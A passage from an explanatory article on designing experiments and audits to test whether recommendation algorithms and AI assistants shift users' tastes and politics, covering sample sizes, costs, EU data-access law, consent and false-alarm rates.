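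The viewing histories can't fully separate preferences from recommendations, because the real people were also seeing YouTube's suggestions. If the recommender had already changed someone's tastes, the method would count the new tastes as that person's own. The accounts also went through several months of viewing in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently at normal speed.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with people who watch mostly fishing or music videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their partisan scores from a statistical map of about 7.5 million channels, so even a fishing channel could have a score. However, one of the main checks on those scores used lists of left- and right-wing channels, so the scores may be less reliable for fishing channels. If they are reliable, the test could show whether the recommender moves viewers towards one party's tastes, but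 not whether it changes how they vote.

### Real users with randomly assigned recommendations

Only an experiment on people can test whether changing their tastes changes their politics. Researchers would survey participants' tastes and political views, then randomly assign them to feeds that differ only in non-political content. One group might see more hunting and country music, and the other more pottery and jazz. Several months later, the researchers would repeat the survey.

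Using two opposite tastes avoids a problem in the creator experiment, where people who followed non-political creators may have changed because they spent more time on social media. Both groups should spend about the same time on their feeds, which is worth checking because even tiny changes to recommendations can affect use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a campaign that changed at most one in 400 recommendations on a video platform raised total use by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15% that week.

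The researchers must also check the videos people actually see for political content. Even the non-political creators that Chmel and colleagues studied posted some political videos, and a hunting channel might bring up gun laws. If one group sees more political videos than the other, those videos might explain any change in its views.

If the groups' politics diverged, random assignment would show that the recommendations caused it, but not whether the music itself, new friends or a trusted creator was responsible. To investigate that, the researchers could ask participants whom they had met or compare several versions of the feed. The result would apply only to the tastes, country and period they tested.

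### How many people the experiment needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The bell curve supplies the other two numbers, 1.96 for the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

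Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they have earlier survey answers, because they can then adjust for participants' existing views. If answers before and after the experiment correlate at 0.8, researchers need only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²).

| Difference between groups (SD) | People per group | With earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 570 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
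| 0.02 | 39,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.004 | 980,000 | 350,000 |

The table's 0.02 SD is the earlier camping estimate, and its 0.004 SD assumes that only a fifth of the link between taste and politics is causal. Using opposite tastes for the two groups would also allow a smaller sample, because if one group moved 0.02 SD to the right and the other 0.02 SD to the left, the gap would be 0.04 SD.

The required sample sizes count only people who finish the study. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Their sample had 9,386 people, but they received only 3,739 responses to the final survey.

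Stray and colleagues were testing ways to reduce hostility between the parties, for example by promoting posts that appeal to both. Hostility fell by 0.027 SD. By the simple formula, detecting an effect that small would require about 21,500 people per group. The researchers could also use each person's earlier answers, which reduces the number needed, but part of the estimated effect may still be due to chance.

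### Who could run it

A large platform could easily reach enough people. *Outer Limits* (2026) cites a Facebook experiment on voter turnout with 61 million users. Spotify's podcast experiment included more than 850,000 subscribers, so it could have detected an effect of about 0.006 SD if all of them had also answered a political survey. But a platform has little commercial reason to look for such an effect, and would risk a scandal if it found one.

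Outsiders can run such a test with a browser extension, though Stray and colleagues' version could not change what people saw in mobile apps. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), which announced the competition behind the study, recruiting and paying participants to test one algorithm costs about $50,000. Each algorithm had about 1,400 people, so the cost was roughly $36 per person. At that price, two groups of 39,000 would cost $2.8 million, or about $7 million if only 40% of participants finished.

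*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and test them on real users without the company's cooperation. But Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook, and people who choose it may differ politically from the general public.

The law does more to help outside researchers get data than to help them run experiments. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 allow requests for records of what users saw and for the results of a platform's own tests. Researchers could therefore ask whether a platform had ever varied its lifestyle recommendations at random and, if so, what the users in that test watched later.

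However, the Act doesn't oblige a platform to change anyone's feed for an outside study, and a platform's records seldom include how people vote. The Act covers an assistant only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these very large services. The United States has no comparable federal law. American auditors who use test accounts often work without permission, and one team that recently audited X relied on a court decision and advice from a law clinic.

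### Difficulties and possible answers

A difference in recommendations may simply reflect what users want. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, controlled by AI agents with 14 different characters. Accounts with the same character followed the same instructions, but some gave X a different age, gender or location. If their feeds differ by more than chance would explain, X must be responding to those details.

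An auditor could also compare an assistant's suggestions with people's real tastes. If 55% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats like camping, an assistant that suggests it to 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats is exaggerating the difference. People believe in many lifestyle differences between the parties that don't exist, and an assistant trained on their writing may have learned the same stereotypes.

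Tests on real people require data about their political opinions. EU law gives this data special protection, so researchers generally need explicit consent or another specific legal basis. Paired tests with invented users don't require such data. In an experiment on a platform, an independent research group could hold the survey answers and give the company only group averages, so that the company never learns any individual's politics.

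Consent is harder to get when the experiment is meant to influence people without their noticing. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions, and moderators of a Reddit forum later reported that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without telling its members. Participants in a taste experiment could agree in advance to altered recommendations and political surveys, and learn the exact purpose afterwards, because knowing it at the start might change their answers.

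Testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking results later. Still, if the outcomes were independent and nothing had any effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. They found three, which would happen only about 1% of the time under those assumptions. In the audit of X, significant effects for individual characters were about twice as common as expected by chance, so roughly half of them were probably false alarms.

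Researchers can use a stricter significance threshold, but this requires more people. With ten outcomes and a 0.5% threshold for each, detecting 0.02 SD would take about 67,000 people per group instead of 39,000. Researchers would need fewer people if they registered one main outcome, such as a left–right scale, and treated the rest as exploratory. They could then repeat the experiment if an exploratory result looked important.

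Statistics can't determine how large an effect should worry us. A shift of 0.02 SD could decide a close election, but many ordinary business decisions might have side effects of that size. Some people would object to any deliberate attempt to shift political views, however small the effect, and no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. A regulator or legislature, rather than the company, could set the threshold before the test and make it stricter for deliberate influence.

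The experiment must then be large enough to rule out effects above that threshold. If 1,600 people per group showed no difference, the margin of error would still be about 0.07 SD either way. With 39,000 per group, it would be 0.014 SD, small enough to rule out a shift of 0.02 SD.
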